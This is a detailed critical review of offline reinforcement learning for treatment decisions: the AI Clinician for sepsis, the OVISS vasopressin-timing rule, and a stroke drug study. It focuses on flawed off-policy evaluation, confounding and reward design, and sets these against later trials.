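Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) concluded in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the AI Clinician's treatments have a reliably higher average value than the ones clinicians gave. Critics have questioned nearly every part of the system. Many later groups copied its design or reused its data, so some of the objections apply to their work too.

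### How the system works

The team, mostly at Imperial College London, developed the policy on MIMIC-III, then tested it on a database that Philips maintains for intensive-care units across the United States.

| | MIMIC-III | Philips database |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with sepsis | 17,083 | 79,073 |
| Intensive-care units | 5 | 128 |
| Period used | 24 hours before sepsis began to 48 hours after | First 72 hours in intensive care |
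| Patients who received a vasopressor | 35% | 30% |
| Outcome | Death within 90 days (18.9%) | Death in hospital (16.4%) |

Komorowski and colleagues built the policy as follows:

1. Summarise 48 variables for each patient in four-hour steps.
2. Sort all the steps into 750 clusters with similar measurements. Each cluster is a state.
3. Group the doses into the usual grid of 25 treatments.
4. Count how often each treatment in each state led to every other state, to death or to discharge. Ignore transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy chooses only among treatments clinicians used relatively often.
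5. Score survival as +100 and death as −100, discounted by 1% per step, and find the treatment with the highest expected score in each state.
6. Repeat this 500 times with different random selections of 80% of the patients, and evaluate each policy on the other 20%.
7. Keep the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound.

For the evaluation they used weighted importance sampling, with bootstrapping to find the bounds. They softened each policy by 1%.

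They also excluded patients whose treatment clinicians had withdrawn. They identified these patients as those who had received a vasopressor, stopped receiving it at the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours.

### An estimate with almost no deaths

On the Philips data, the median estimated value was 56.9 for clinicians and 84.5 for the policy. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients received a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have received one 30% of the time under the policy.

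The clinicians' figure fits the recorded death rate. With 16.4% of patients dying, the average score before discounting is 67.2. A full 72-hour record has 18 decisions, and 17 steps of discounting reduce the score to 56.6. A patient who survives with a full record scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3, so if most patients had full records, an average of 84.5 would mean that practically nobody died. Even without discounting, that average would mean a death rate below 8%, less than half the recorded rate.

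Better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to achieve that. Komorowski and colleagues themselves hope for much less. They point out that reducing sepsis deaths by even a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year.

Keeping the best of 500 policies is also likely to overstate how good that policy is, an effect called the winner's curse. The separate test on Philips patients protects well against this, and few studies in this field have one, but it doesn't protect against errors in the method that affect both databases. The researchers also checked how much their result depended on the model of clinicians' choices, by evaluating one fixed policy with 500 different models built in the same way. The policy's lower bound was above the clinicians' upper bound with 66.4% of the models. Results from the other third would not have supported the claim.

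### Fewest deaths where doses matched

In the Philips data, patients' vasopressor doses were very close to the recommended ones 58% of the time, and their fluid doses 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's, and it rose as doses moved away from the recommendation in either direction. This U-shaped relationship was the result that attracted the most attention.

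This is weak evidence that the policy's doses are the right ones, because most of the agreement on vasopressors was agreement to give none. Clinicians gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, so both chose none at least 53% of the time. Agreement on an actual dose can account for at most 5 of the 58 percentage points. Patients who don't need a vasopressor are usually less ill, and fewer of them die whatever a policy recommends.

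Gottesman and colleagues showed that the curve is weak evidence for a policy. They drew it for a policy they had learned from MIMIC, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave treatment. All three produced the same U shape, and the curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy shows why. It always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap between its recommendation and the real dose equals the real dose. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap. The other policies give nearly the same curve because a few patients receive very high doses, and on a scale that includes them, the typical dose at every level except the highest is close to zero.

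The developers discussed the curve in a long reply to their critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They pointed out a further weakness, which is that the curve uses each patient's average gap, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as having followed the policy perfectly. When they added up the gaps without letting them cancel, the graph looked different.

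The curves also differ between the two databases. In MIMIC, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received much less fluid than the policy recommended. In the Philips data, patients who received up to 1.2 litres less did no worse. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the most detailed critique of the system. The developers replied that the MIMIC test set was small and its curve noisy, and that doctors don't know whether restricting fluid harms patients with sepsis. Both points are reasonable, but if the larger Philips database is the better guide, its curve gives no reason to prefer the policy's fluid doses to lower ones.

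### Objections to this particular system

Some of the disagreement concerns choices that another team could make differently while still learning from records.

Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician and plotted its advice for one patient. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg, yet their version recommended no treatment. They concluded that the AI Clinician fails to learn how blood pressure relates to the need for treatment.

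The developers objected that this was a different model. Jeter and colleagues had used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Of these patients, 40% had died. The patient was also unusual, because clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little change in the vasopressor dose, probably for reasons that were not in the record.

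The developers are right that one patient in a rebuilt model can't show how the original behaves. Jeter and colleagues had asked for the original code in October 2018 and received a link to it only in February 2019, shortly before they published. A count of how often the AI Clinician itself recommends leaving low blood pressure untreated would have been more informative than either argument.

Jeter and colleagues also feared the opposite error. Four-hour averages can hide a collapse in blood pressure, so a policy that learns from them might give vasopressors to patients whose pressure really is normal, which they regard as plainly harmful. They added that two thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor and so did not need the system.

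Komorowski and colleagues replied that this criticism treats clinicians' decisions as the gold standard. They argued that low doses of vasopressor given early might spare patients excess fluid, and cited a randomised trial published in 2019 in which early norepinephrine controlled shock more often. They conceded that four-hour time steps are "quite coarse" and that the first version of the AI Clinician might have learned some wrong decisions.

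The trial makes the recommendation plausible, but controlling shock does not ensure survival. The policy may also have learned incorrectly from the records, because its data preparation could have introduced the timing error described earlier. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues reused most of that preparation but removed the four-hour fluid total from the patient's state, because that total was part of the treatment the policy was supposed to choose.

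Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician for rewarding only survival and not also the maintenance of safe blood pressure. The developers have the better argument on this point. They cite trials in which different blood-pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and others in which treatments improved short-term measurements but reduced survival.

Jeter and colleagues saw no evidence that the AI Clinician's table of transitions between 750 states described patients accurately. In response, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients, using the table to move them between states and choosing treatments as clinicians would have. Among the simulated patients, 22.47% died and the average stay was 14.5 steps, compared with 22.5% and 14.4 steps among real patients.

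This agreement is nearly automatic. The table consists of counts from real patients, so replaying it with clinicians' own choices reproduces the number of patients who entered each state and the number who died, even if the states are badly chosen. To support the policy, the simulation would have to predict what happens under different treatments, and those predictions can't be checked because the records don't show how the same patients would have fared under them.

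Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, the match fell to 14%. The AI Clinician uses one of 500 clusterings, so a patient's recommended dose may depend heavily on which one was selected.

Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's five authors, also co-wrote Gottesman and colleagues' paper, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper. The developers therefore knew of this problem and of the U-shaped curves when they published.

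Only about 2% of the 3.3 million admissions in the Philips database, which supplied the test data, reached the final analysis. Jeter and colleagues questioned the quality of the data because they calculated from the published flow chart that 83.5% of the patients would have had sepsis, an implausibly high rate. The developers showed that this calculation omitted more than 900,000 patients who had no suspected infection. Including them lowers the rate to about 10%.

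The developers excluded many hospitals because their records did not show infusion rates in real time. This was sensible, since including inaccurate doses would be worse than losing those hospitals' data. But the result then applies to units with good electronic records, and other hospitals may also differ in staffing and equipment.

### Objections to the whole approach

The remaining objections concern what anyone can learn from records of other people's decisions, so better data or shorter time steps would not remove them.

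In most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues built, a policy of never giving either treatment had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' care. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that the evaluation was broken. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the comparison is meaningless because importance sampling discards every patient who received either treatment, leaving only the healthiest. They said the same effect can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. If the effect were strong, they argued, the AI Clinician would have learned to recommend no treatment.

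The reply shows that the AI Clinician is not effectively a no-drug policy, but it also accepts that this evaluation method can give a harmful policy a high score by dropping the sickest patients. The same effect can raise the score of a policy that recommends plenty of vasopressor, if clinicians' doses match its recommendations mainly in mild cases. The figures on matching for the Philips patients suggest that this happened with the AI Clinician.

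The AI Clinician's learning step used the table of transitions, and importance sampling was used only afterwards, to choose among the 500 policies. Jeter and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that the AI Clinician learned to avoid treating very sick patients because of importance sampling. However, importance sampling could still favour a policy that departed from what clinicians did in the hardest cases.

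Gottesman and colleagues measured how few patients such an estimate can depend on. They learned a policy with 750 clusters, as in the AI Clinician, and evaluated it on 3,855 test patients. On average, only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. These patients were unrepresentative, with an average stay of 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group.

Which policy looked best also depended on the estimator. With one weighted method, never treating anyone appeared to beat both the clinicians and the learned policy. With a doubly robust version, the learned policy came first. A third estimate, taken directly from the fitted model of patients, gave the learned policy a value of 70, although with the discounting used, saving every patient would have scored only about 50 for stays of average length.

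The AI Clinician's figures suggest a similar problem. The middle half of its bootstrap estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7. The lower figure equals the score of a single survivor with a full record, and the upper one is within a tenth of a point of a survivor's score after 13 steps of discounting. When the researchers delayed slow laboratory results by four hours, because clinicians would not have had them at once, the median became 85.1 and the upper quartile 86.0. Those are the scores of survivors after 16 and 15 steps. Weighted importance sampling produces such numbers when a handful of survivors carry nearly all the weight. That this happened here is an inference from the published figures, but it would also explain why the estimate implies almost no deaths.

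Softening the policy helps little. A patient who received one treatment other than the recommended one still counts, but with less than 1/2,000 of the weight of a patient who received the recommended treatment, if clinicians were equally likely to choose either.

The developers replied that the AI Clinician stays within normal practice. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. That makes each of those recommendations less unusual, but it doesn't provide enough patients to evaluate the policy. In the earlier 18-decision example, even a 50% chance of agreement at every step left almost no patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout. The other 237 states are more worrying, because the policy recommends a treatment that clinicians chose at most 5% of the time. The developers acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is "a very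 difficult problem" and said they were open to better methods.

Confounding is another concern. The 2018 paper says the available data only partly represent the patient's true condition, and the 2019 reply anticipates combining reinforcement learning with causal methods from statistics. Neither gives a limit on how strong a hidden confounder could be. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of sepsis tools, says the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "is rarely true" and recommends treating the output of most such algorithms as hypotheses to test.

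Treatment may also vary too little for a policy to learn from it. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) tested whether knowing a sepsis patient's treatments helps predict how the illness will change. In preliminary results, adding the treatments did not significantly improve the predictions. One explanation is that clinicians treat similar patients in similar ways, so the treatment adds little information beyond the patient's condition. If so, a policy's choice of the best dose rests on very few real comparisons.

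Suchi Saria's commentary on the AI Clinician, *Individualized sepsis treatment using reinforcement learning*, appeared in the same issue of *Nature Medicine*. A short paper, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, followed in January 2019. Gottesman was its first author, and three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. The developers cite the guidelines as a safe, risk-conscious way to move from records to patients. They also stress in their reply that the AI Clinician is a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and that it needs prospective trials. Later studies have presented its recommendations to clinicians.

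### What later tests found

Luo and colleagues compared ten policies on MIMIC-III data but did not include the AI Clinician's own policy. They used nine performance measures, three rewards, 13 groups of patients and five repetitions, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five policies were deliberately naive, such as one that chose doses at random and one that always gave the maximum. Another imitated clinicians, and the other four came from standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

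The table shows some results for a reward based on an early-warning score, which measures how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. Higher values, closer to zero, are better.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
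| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

The clinicians' actual score was −4.39. Random doses scored better than clinicians under weighted importance sampling, and almost as well as the best learning algorithm. Every policy in the table scored far better than clinicians under the doubly robust method, and giving everyone the maximum dose of both treatments ranked second among all ten policies. That policy would be dangerous in practice, so the evaluation must be at fault.

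Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the model of clinicians' choices. Its errors were largest for treatments it gave a low probability, and these treatments get the largest weights. Calibrating the model had helped in some of the studies described earlier, but here it made the most extreme weights even larger.

Some results favored reinforcement learning. With survival as the reward, the choice closest to the AI Clinician's design, the learning algorithms generally scored higher than the naive policies. In one group of patients whose risk was falling quickly, conservative Q-learning also beat imitation of clinicians on nearly every measure. But these scores come from the same estimators that rated maximum doses so highly. Outscoring naive policies seems a reasonable minimum for a learned policy in any new study, and failure to do so is a strong reason to disregard the estimate.

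Another kind of test examines how a policy's recommendations change with the patient's condition, without relying on value estimates. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) audited two models trained on MIMIC-III data, which they prepared in the same way as the AI Clinician's. One was a Medical Decision Transformer, which learns to reproduce clinicians' doses from a patient's measurements and earlier treatments. The other was their own design, which combines imitation with conservative Q-learning and doesn't take earlier treatments as input. They presented the audit in November 2026 at the annual symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association.

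For each test patient, they replaced the lactate values over 24 hours with a fixed level, left everything else unchanged and recorded the recommended treatment, repeating this for 15 levels. As lactate rose, their own model increased treatment by about 10%, consistent with guidelines that call for more intensive treatment. The Decision Transformer reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels and by less at the most extreme ones.

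The Decision Transformer failed the audit, but a hospital that relied on standard measures would have chosen it. It reproduced clinicians' doses much more closely than the other model did, and its FQE value was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4.

Ren and Liao's explanation is that clinicians reduce treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care, often while lactate is very high. A model that imitates the records would learn to reduce treatment without the reason for doing so. This is plausible and would be a clear case of confounding by something the record leaves out. But the data don't label comfort care, so the audit can't confirm it. The two models also differ in their inputs, training and use of value estimates, any of which could have caused the difference.

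The measure of treatment combines fluid and vasopressor in one number, so it does not show that the Decision Transformer reduced vasopressors in particular, which is what the paper's abstract claims. In a separate test of vasopressors alone, the researchers lowered blood pressure step by step, either by itself or while raising heart rate and lactate. Their own model increased the vasopressor dose more steeply when all three worsened, while the Decision Transformer responded almost the same way in both cases.

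Such an audit tests agreement with guidelines, not survival, and Ren and Liao recommend it as a screen that a policy should pass before any trial. It also sets lactate to extreme values while leaving other measurements unchanged, a combination that may not occur in real patients. The results for lactate and blood pressure come from a single training run of each model.

The AI Clinician has not been through this audit. Its developers tried to exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn, but their rule would not exclude a patient whose clinicians decided not to raise the vasopressor dose further, or who died more than a day after the vasopressor was stopped. The same kind of confounding could therefore have affected its recommendations.

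Ren and Liao also applied both models, without retraining, to MIMIC-IV, which covers later patients at the same hospital. The Decision Transformer now recommended less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate worsened along with blood pressure than when only blood pressure fell. Ren and Liao connect this result with a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine* by Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues on the difficulty of transferring sepsis policies from intensive care to emergency care.

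The AI Clinician's design gives reason to expect trouble in emergency departments. It assigns every new patient to the nearest of its 750 clusters, however distant, and all the clusters come from intensive-care patients. Someone who has just arrived in an emergency department has few test results and perhaps no treatment yet, but would still receive a dose based on the nearest intensive-care cluster. The Philips test covered 128 units, all of them intensive-care units, so it provides no evidence about emergency patients.

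## Two recent studies: vasopressin in septic shock and drugs after stroke

Two recent studies applied offline reinforcement learning to a smaller problem than the AI Clinician's choice among 25 doses and reached opposite conclusions. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor and found lower mortality among patients whose care matched the rule. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* examined drug treatment after a stroke and found an apparent gain over physicians, but concluded that it was not real. The results of both studies changed with the reward used.

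### A rule for adding vasopressin

Clinicians treat septic shock with norepinephrine first. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays low, but there is little evidence about when to add it, and practice varies. In the OVISS study, researchers used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin. Every hour for up to five days, the rule determined whether to start the drug or wait, but not what dose to give. The researchers tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Data for the larger group came from a Pittsburgh hospital group and two databases, MIMIC-IV and a public one from Philips.

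The table compares the rule with clinicians' decisions for the 10,217 external patients. The last four rows give medians at the time vasopressin started.

| | Clinicians | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

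Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's reward at 31 points above the clinicians' (95% interval, 15 to 52). To compare deaths, the researchers noted whether clinicians had done what the rule recommended each hour, then used a weighted regression to adjust for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death were lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the external patients died in hospital. If that odds ratio applied to a whole stay, it would reduce the death rate to about 36%, or five fewer deaths per 100 patients.

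But the odds ratio compares hours of care, and clinicians followed the rule for a whole stay in very few patients. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 of the patients who received it, but only 338 received it in the recommended hour. If all the published counts refer to the external patients, another 509 did not receive the drug and the rule never recommended it for them. Clinicians therefore followed the rule throughout for about 850 of 10,217 patients, or 8%. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis test had far fewer matching patients, only 25, but the 338 here still have to represent all 8,884 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin.

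*OVISS*, an appraisal on the intensive-care review site The Bottom Line, raises related concerns. The learning algorithm had no penalty for choosing treatments that clinicians rarely gave to patients in a similar state. The researchers also capped large weights in the regression, and The Bottom Line asks how many they had to cap, because capping adds bias.

### What the reward paid for

The Bottom Line lists the points that the algorithm tried to maximise:

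| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower SOFA score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovering to 65 or more over the next four hours | +1 |

Under this points system, a patient who dies can score higher than one who survives. In The Bottom Line's example, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival. One who dies after 44 hours earns 44 points and loses 20 for dying, which also leaves 24. With the study's discount of 1% per hour, the patient who died scores 22.8 and the one who left scores 21.4.

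Looking ahead several hours also allows one improvement to be counted several times. If a patient's SOFA score falls by one point and stays there, each of the six hours before the fall earns 3 points, for a total of 18. A lasting cut in the norepinephrine dose earns another 4. Before discounting, those 22 points exceed the penalty for a death.

Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets clinicians reduce norepinephrine. The standard SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so an algorithm could gain reward by starting vasopressin even if no more patients survived. This may help explain why the rule gave the drug to 87% of patients.

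Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, make a similar criticism and propose repeating the analysis with a reward in which small improvements can never outweigh a death. When the OVISS team gave every component of the reward the same weight, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, so this test can't show what a reward centred on survival would have produced.

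The odds ratio is less vulnerable to this problem because it is calculated from deaths, not reward points. A poor reward can lead to a poor rule, but it can't by itself make patients whose care matched the rule more likely to survive, whereas confounding can.

### How firm is the odds ratio?

The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care matched the rule |
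|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pittsburgh patients | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | not statistically significant |
| Equal reward weights | not statistically significant |

The lower discount factor is the easiest of these to excuse. At 0.99 per hour, a death three days away still counts for almost half of its 20 points, but at 0.95 it counts for only half a point. An algorithm that barely takes later deaths into account should be worse at preventing them. The two-hour result is harder to dismiss, because a benefit that depends on the exact hour of starting would be fragile in practice. But a loss of statistical significance doesn't prove that the effect disappeared.

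The estimated gain in reward was 15 points in the 628 California patients set aside for testing, with an interval from −48 to 129. This group was too small to show much either way.

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, the strength a hidden confounder would need to explain the association away. More than 15% of patients died, so the calculation starts with the square root of the odds ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, its inverse is 1.11, and

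1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

Applying the same steps to 0.91, the end of the interval nearest to no effect, gives 1.27. A factor that was 27% more common when care matched the rule, and that reduced the risk of death by a similar ratio, could therefore make the interval include no effect. The paper describes a confounder that raises both adherence to the rule and mortality, which would hide a benefit rather than produce a false one.

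Plausible candidates include the source of infection and how soon surgeons dealt with it (for example, by draining an abscess), which the records did not include. Murray and colleagues add antibiotics, culture results and other vasopressors.

An E-value of 1.46 is modest given the strength of known risk factors. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes an analysis by Sacha and colleagues of 1,409 patients from two of the databases that OVISS used for testing. The odds of death were nearly twice as high for patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 28 micrograms per minute as for those who started at 9, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.4. After adjustment for norepinephrine dose and lactate, time from shock onset to vasopressin had no clear link with mortality. The analysis included only patients who received vasopressin,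 so it doesn't show whether more patients should receive it.

The OVISS team also used two negative controls, which are tests that should show no effect unless something is wrong. In one, they tested whether matching the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one. It did not, but this test would show no effect even if confounding by severity were strong, because severe illness affects whether patients die, not whether they die in an odd or even hour.

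The other control replaced the rule with a strategy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. Treatment that matched this strategy had no clear link with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). But the effect of giving everyone early vasopressin was unknown, so the strategy makes a poor negative control. It also resembles the OVISS rule, which started the drug in most patients after a median of four hours. If early vasopressin saved lives, this strategy should have shown some benefit too.

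Patients whose treatment matches a rule can have better survival for reasons that have little to do with the rule. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) covers 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.25. At least half of the OVISS rule's starting times would have broken that protocol. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. After adjustment, departing from the protocol was still associated with 2.27 times the odds of death (1.08 to 4.85).

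The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The published percentages imply that 38 of the 57 departures were failures to give vasopressin at high norepinephrine doses, which would usually be errors under the OVISS rule too. Only the other 19 patients started vasopressin early. Irregular heart rhythms were more common among them than among the 38, but 19 patients are too few to show whether early treatment was the cause.

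### A randomised trial of earlier vasopressin

Some readers treated OVISS as evidence for changing practice. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* makes a causal claim in its headline, although the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah warns in the article that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 clinical review, cites OVISS among its reasons for considering vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses.

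A large trial of earlier vasopressin was already under way when OVISS appeared. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two strategies, with the starting order chosen at random. In some months nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and in the others they waited until it reached 0.4. Clinicians could depart from either strategy. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

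The results came out in October 2026. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that earlier vasopressin brought no benefit in a study of 3,959 patients. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), neither mortality nor other outcomes improved.

The trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in OVISS, provided that clinicians mostly followed the assigned strategy. Peltan and colleagues had planned for 2,050 patients, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. With 3,959 patients, the trial had the same chance of detecting a fall of about four percentage points. The OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce mortality from 33% to 28.5%. The trial could easily have missed a difference of one death per 100 patients in either direction.

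The trial did not test the OVISS rule itself, which also considers time since onset, SOFA score and lactate. But the rule selected 87% of patients, which weakens the argument that early vasopressin helps only those it selects. The OVISS team found that three simpler rules did worse than clinicians, but those rules started vasopressin late, for instance only once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7. Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 as a fairer comparison. Beating late rules doesn't show that tailoring the timing to each patient is better than simply starting early, which did not help in the trial.

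Earlier trials also gave reason for caution. Murray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of vasopressin and similar drugs with a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). At 41% mortality, that would mean about two fewer deaths per 100 patients, with a range from five fewer to two more. The benefit implied by OVISS is at the optimistic end of that range. Another trial, *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, is a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic with about 300 patients. That is too few to settle a question about mortality, because the margin of error would be around 11 percentage points.

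### A gain after stroke that disappeared

Kihun Rhee, who works for the South Korean medical AI company JLK, wrote the stroke study using a national registry. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients at 20 hospitals from April 2018 onwards. The policy chose among six combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once soon after admission and again at discharge. Antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants prevent clots, and statins lower cholesterol.

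The outcome was the patient's grade three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward was the negative of this grade divided by 6, with an extra penalty of 0.3 for death and a bonus of 0.1 for a grade of 0 or 1. Apart from the penalty and bonus, improving by one grade raised the reward by 0.167.

Rhee first compared five families of algorithms using the same reward, and none did clearly better than physicians. The study then focused on conservative Q-learning and tried 14 reward designs. The table shows FQE estimates of how much better the learned policies were than physicians. "Early worsening" means a rise of at least four points on a stroke severity scale within 72 hours.

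| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month grade minus predicted grade | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Predictions subtracted from both grade and early worsening | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

A gain of 0.0101 is small, equivalent to about six patients in 100 improving by one grade, but with the second reward alone the study could have reported a highly significant improvement over physicians. Subtracting each patient's predicted outcome removed most of the improvement. It also reduced the gain in outcomes after one year from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

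Rhee attributes the change to what the paper calls *reward-embedded confounding*. Patients with severe strokes receive different drugs and have worse outcomes whatever they receive. A reward based on the outcome therefore partly measures how ill patients were at the start, and a learned policy might be credited with differences that come from this initial severity. Subtracting the predicted outcome is meant to leave only the part of the outcome that treatment could have changed.

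### Confounding or estimation error?

There is a simple way to test this explanation. Let f(x) be the outcome score predicted from a patient's condition x at the start. Subtracting f(x) from every patient's reward lowers a policy's value by the average of f(x), apart from discounting. Call this amount c. The learned policy and the physicians start with the same patients, so c is the same for both:

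(V(new) − c) − (V(physicians) − c) = V(new) − V(physicians)

For example, suppose patients would average a grade of 2.4 under a new policy and 2.5 under physicians, and the average prediction is 2.5. After subtraction the averages are −0.1 and 0, so the new policy is still better by 0.1. If the evaluation were exact, subtracting a prediction based on the starting state could not remove a gain.

Subtracting the predicted death rate also does not remove bias from an unmeasured confounder. In the earlier drug example, where the record omitted severity, 41% of treated patients and 14% of untreated patients died. All the patients looked alike in the record, so the predicted death rate was 27.5% for everyone. Subtracting it leaves +13.5 points for treated patients and −13.5 for untreated patients, so the misleading gap is still 27 points.

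Subtracting Rhee's prediction can still matter when the evaluation is imperfect. Most of the variation in outcomes after a stroke comes from how ill patients were, and FQE has to model all of it to find a small effect of treatment. If its model captures severity poorly, some of the difference between mild and severe cases can look like a treatment effect. This distortion comes from the poorly fitted model, not the reward. Rhee's prediction accounts for 70% of the variation in outcomes, so removing it makes FQE's task easier.

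Some of Rhee's results point to estimation error. The study tested all four combinations of including or omitting the two subtractions, one for the three-month grade and one for early worsening. The paper reports the gains for three combinations, and its average effects imply a gain of +0.0061 for the fourth.

| | Early worsening as recorded | Early worsening minus prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grade as recorded | +0.0101 | +0.0061 |
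| Grade minus prediction | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

In the bottom row, the reward is changed only by subtracting predicted early worsening, which should make no difference. The estimate moves by 0.0090, almost as much as the original gain. This shift is not statistically significant by Rhee's test (p = 0.279), so changes of this size can arise from noise. Yet the 95% interval for the −0.0065 result lies entirely below zero. Taken at face value, the estimates show that the method has a significant benefit with one reward and causes significant harm with another.

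Rhee also ran an analysis without reinforcement learning, fitting separate models for patients who did and did not receive a statin and comparing their predictions for each patient. The estimated benefit of statins fell by 75% after subtraction, from 0.0355 to 0.0088, which Rhee counts as independent support. But these models used 719 of the 743 variables used to make the prediction. Both models could already adjust for whatever the subtraction removed, so if they had fitted perfectly, the estimated benefit would have stayed at 0.0355.

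The unadjusted figure is unstable. It corresponds to about 0.21 grades on the Rankin scale, while another appendix, using the same type of model and the same 44,974 patients, gives an average benefit of 0.006 grades. Only 4,403 of these patients had not received a statin, so the model for untreated patients had much less data.

The appendices also show that the rewards differed in other ways:

- The rewards with predictions subtracted dropped the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. Preventing a death but leaving the patient severely disabled, at grade 5, was worth 0.467 under the standard reward and 0.167 afterwards. This change alone could reduce a gain by up to 64%, and the first subtraction reduced it by 52%.
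- Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, so the estimates don't all describe the same policy.
- The prediction used 743 variables and the policy's state only 421. Subtraction may therefore have corrected for recorded confounders that the state left out. That would be ordinary confounding, and adding those variables to the state would address it too.
- The prediction may have used information from after treatment began. The paper describes its variables as available at admission, but the list of exclusions suggests that disability at discharge and length of stay remained among them. If a drug improved a patient's condition by discharge, subtracting a prediction based on that condition would remove some of the drug's benefit.

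Rhee estimates that subtraction removes at most 27% of a true treatment effect. One of the two checks behind this figure added artificial effects to the final outcomes and measured how much of them remained after subtraction. It left patients' other variables unchanged, so it could not detect whether subtraction also removes the part of an effect that comes through patients' condition at discharge.

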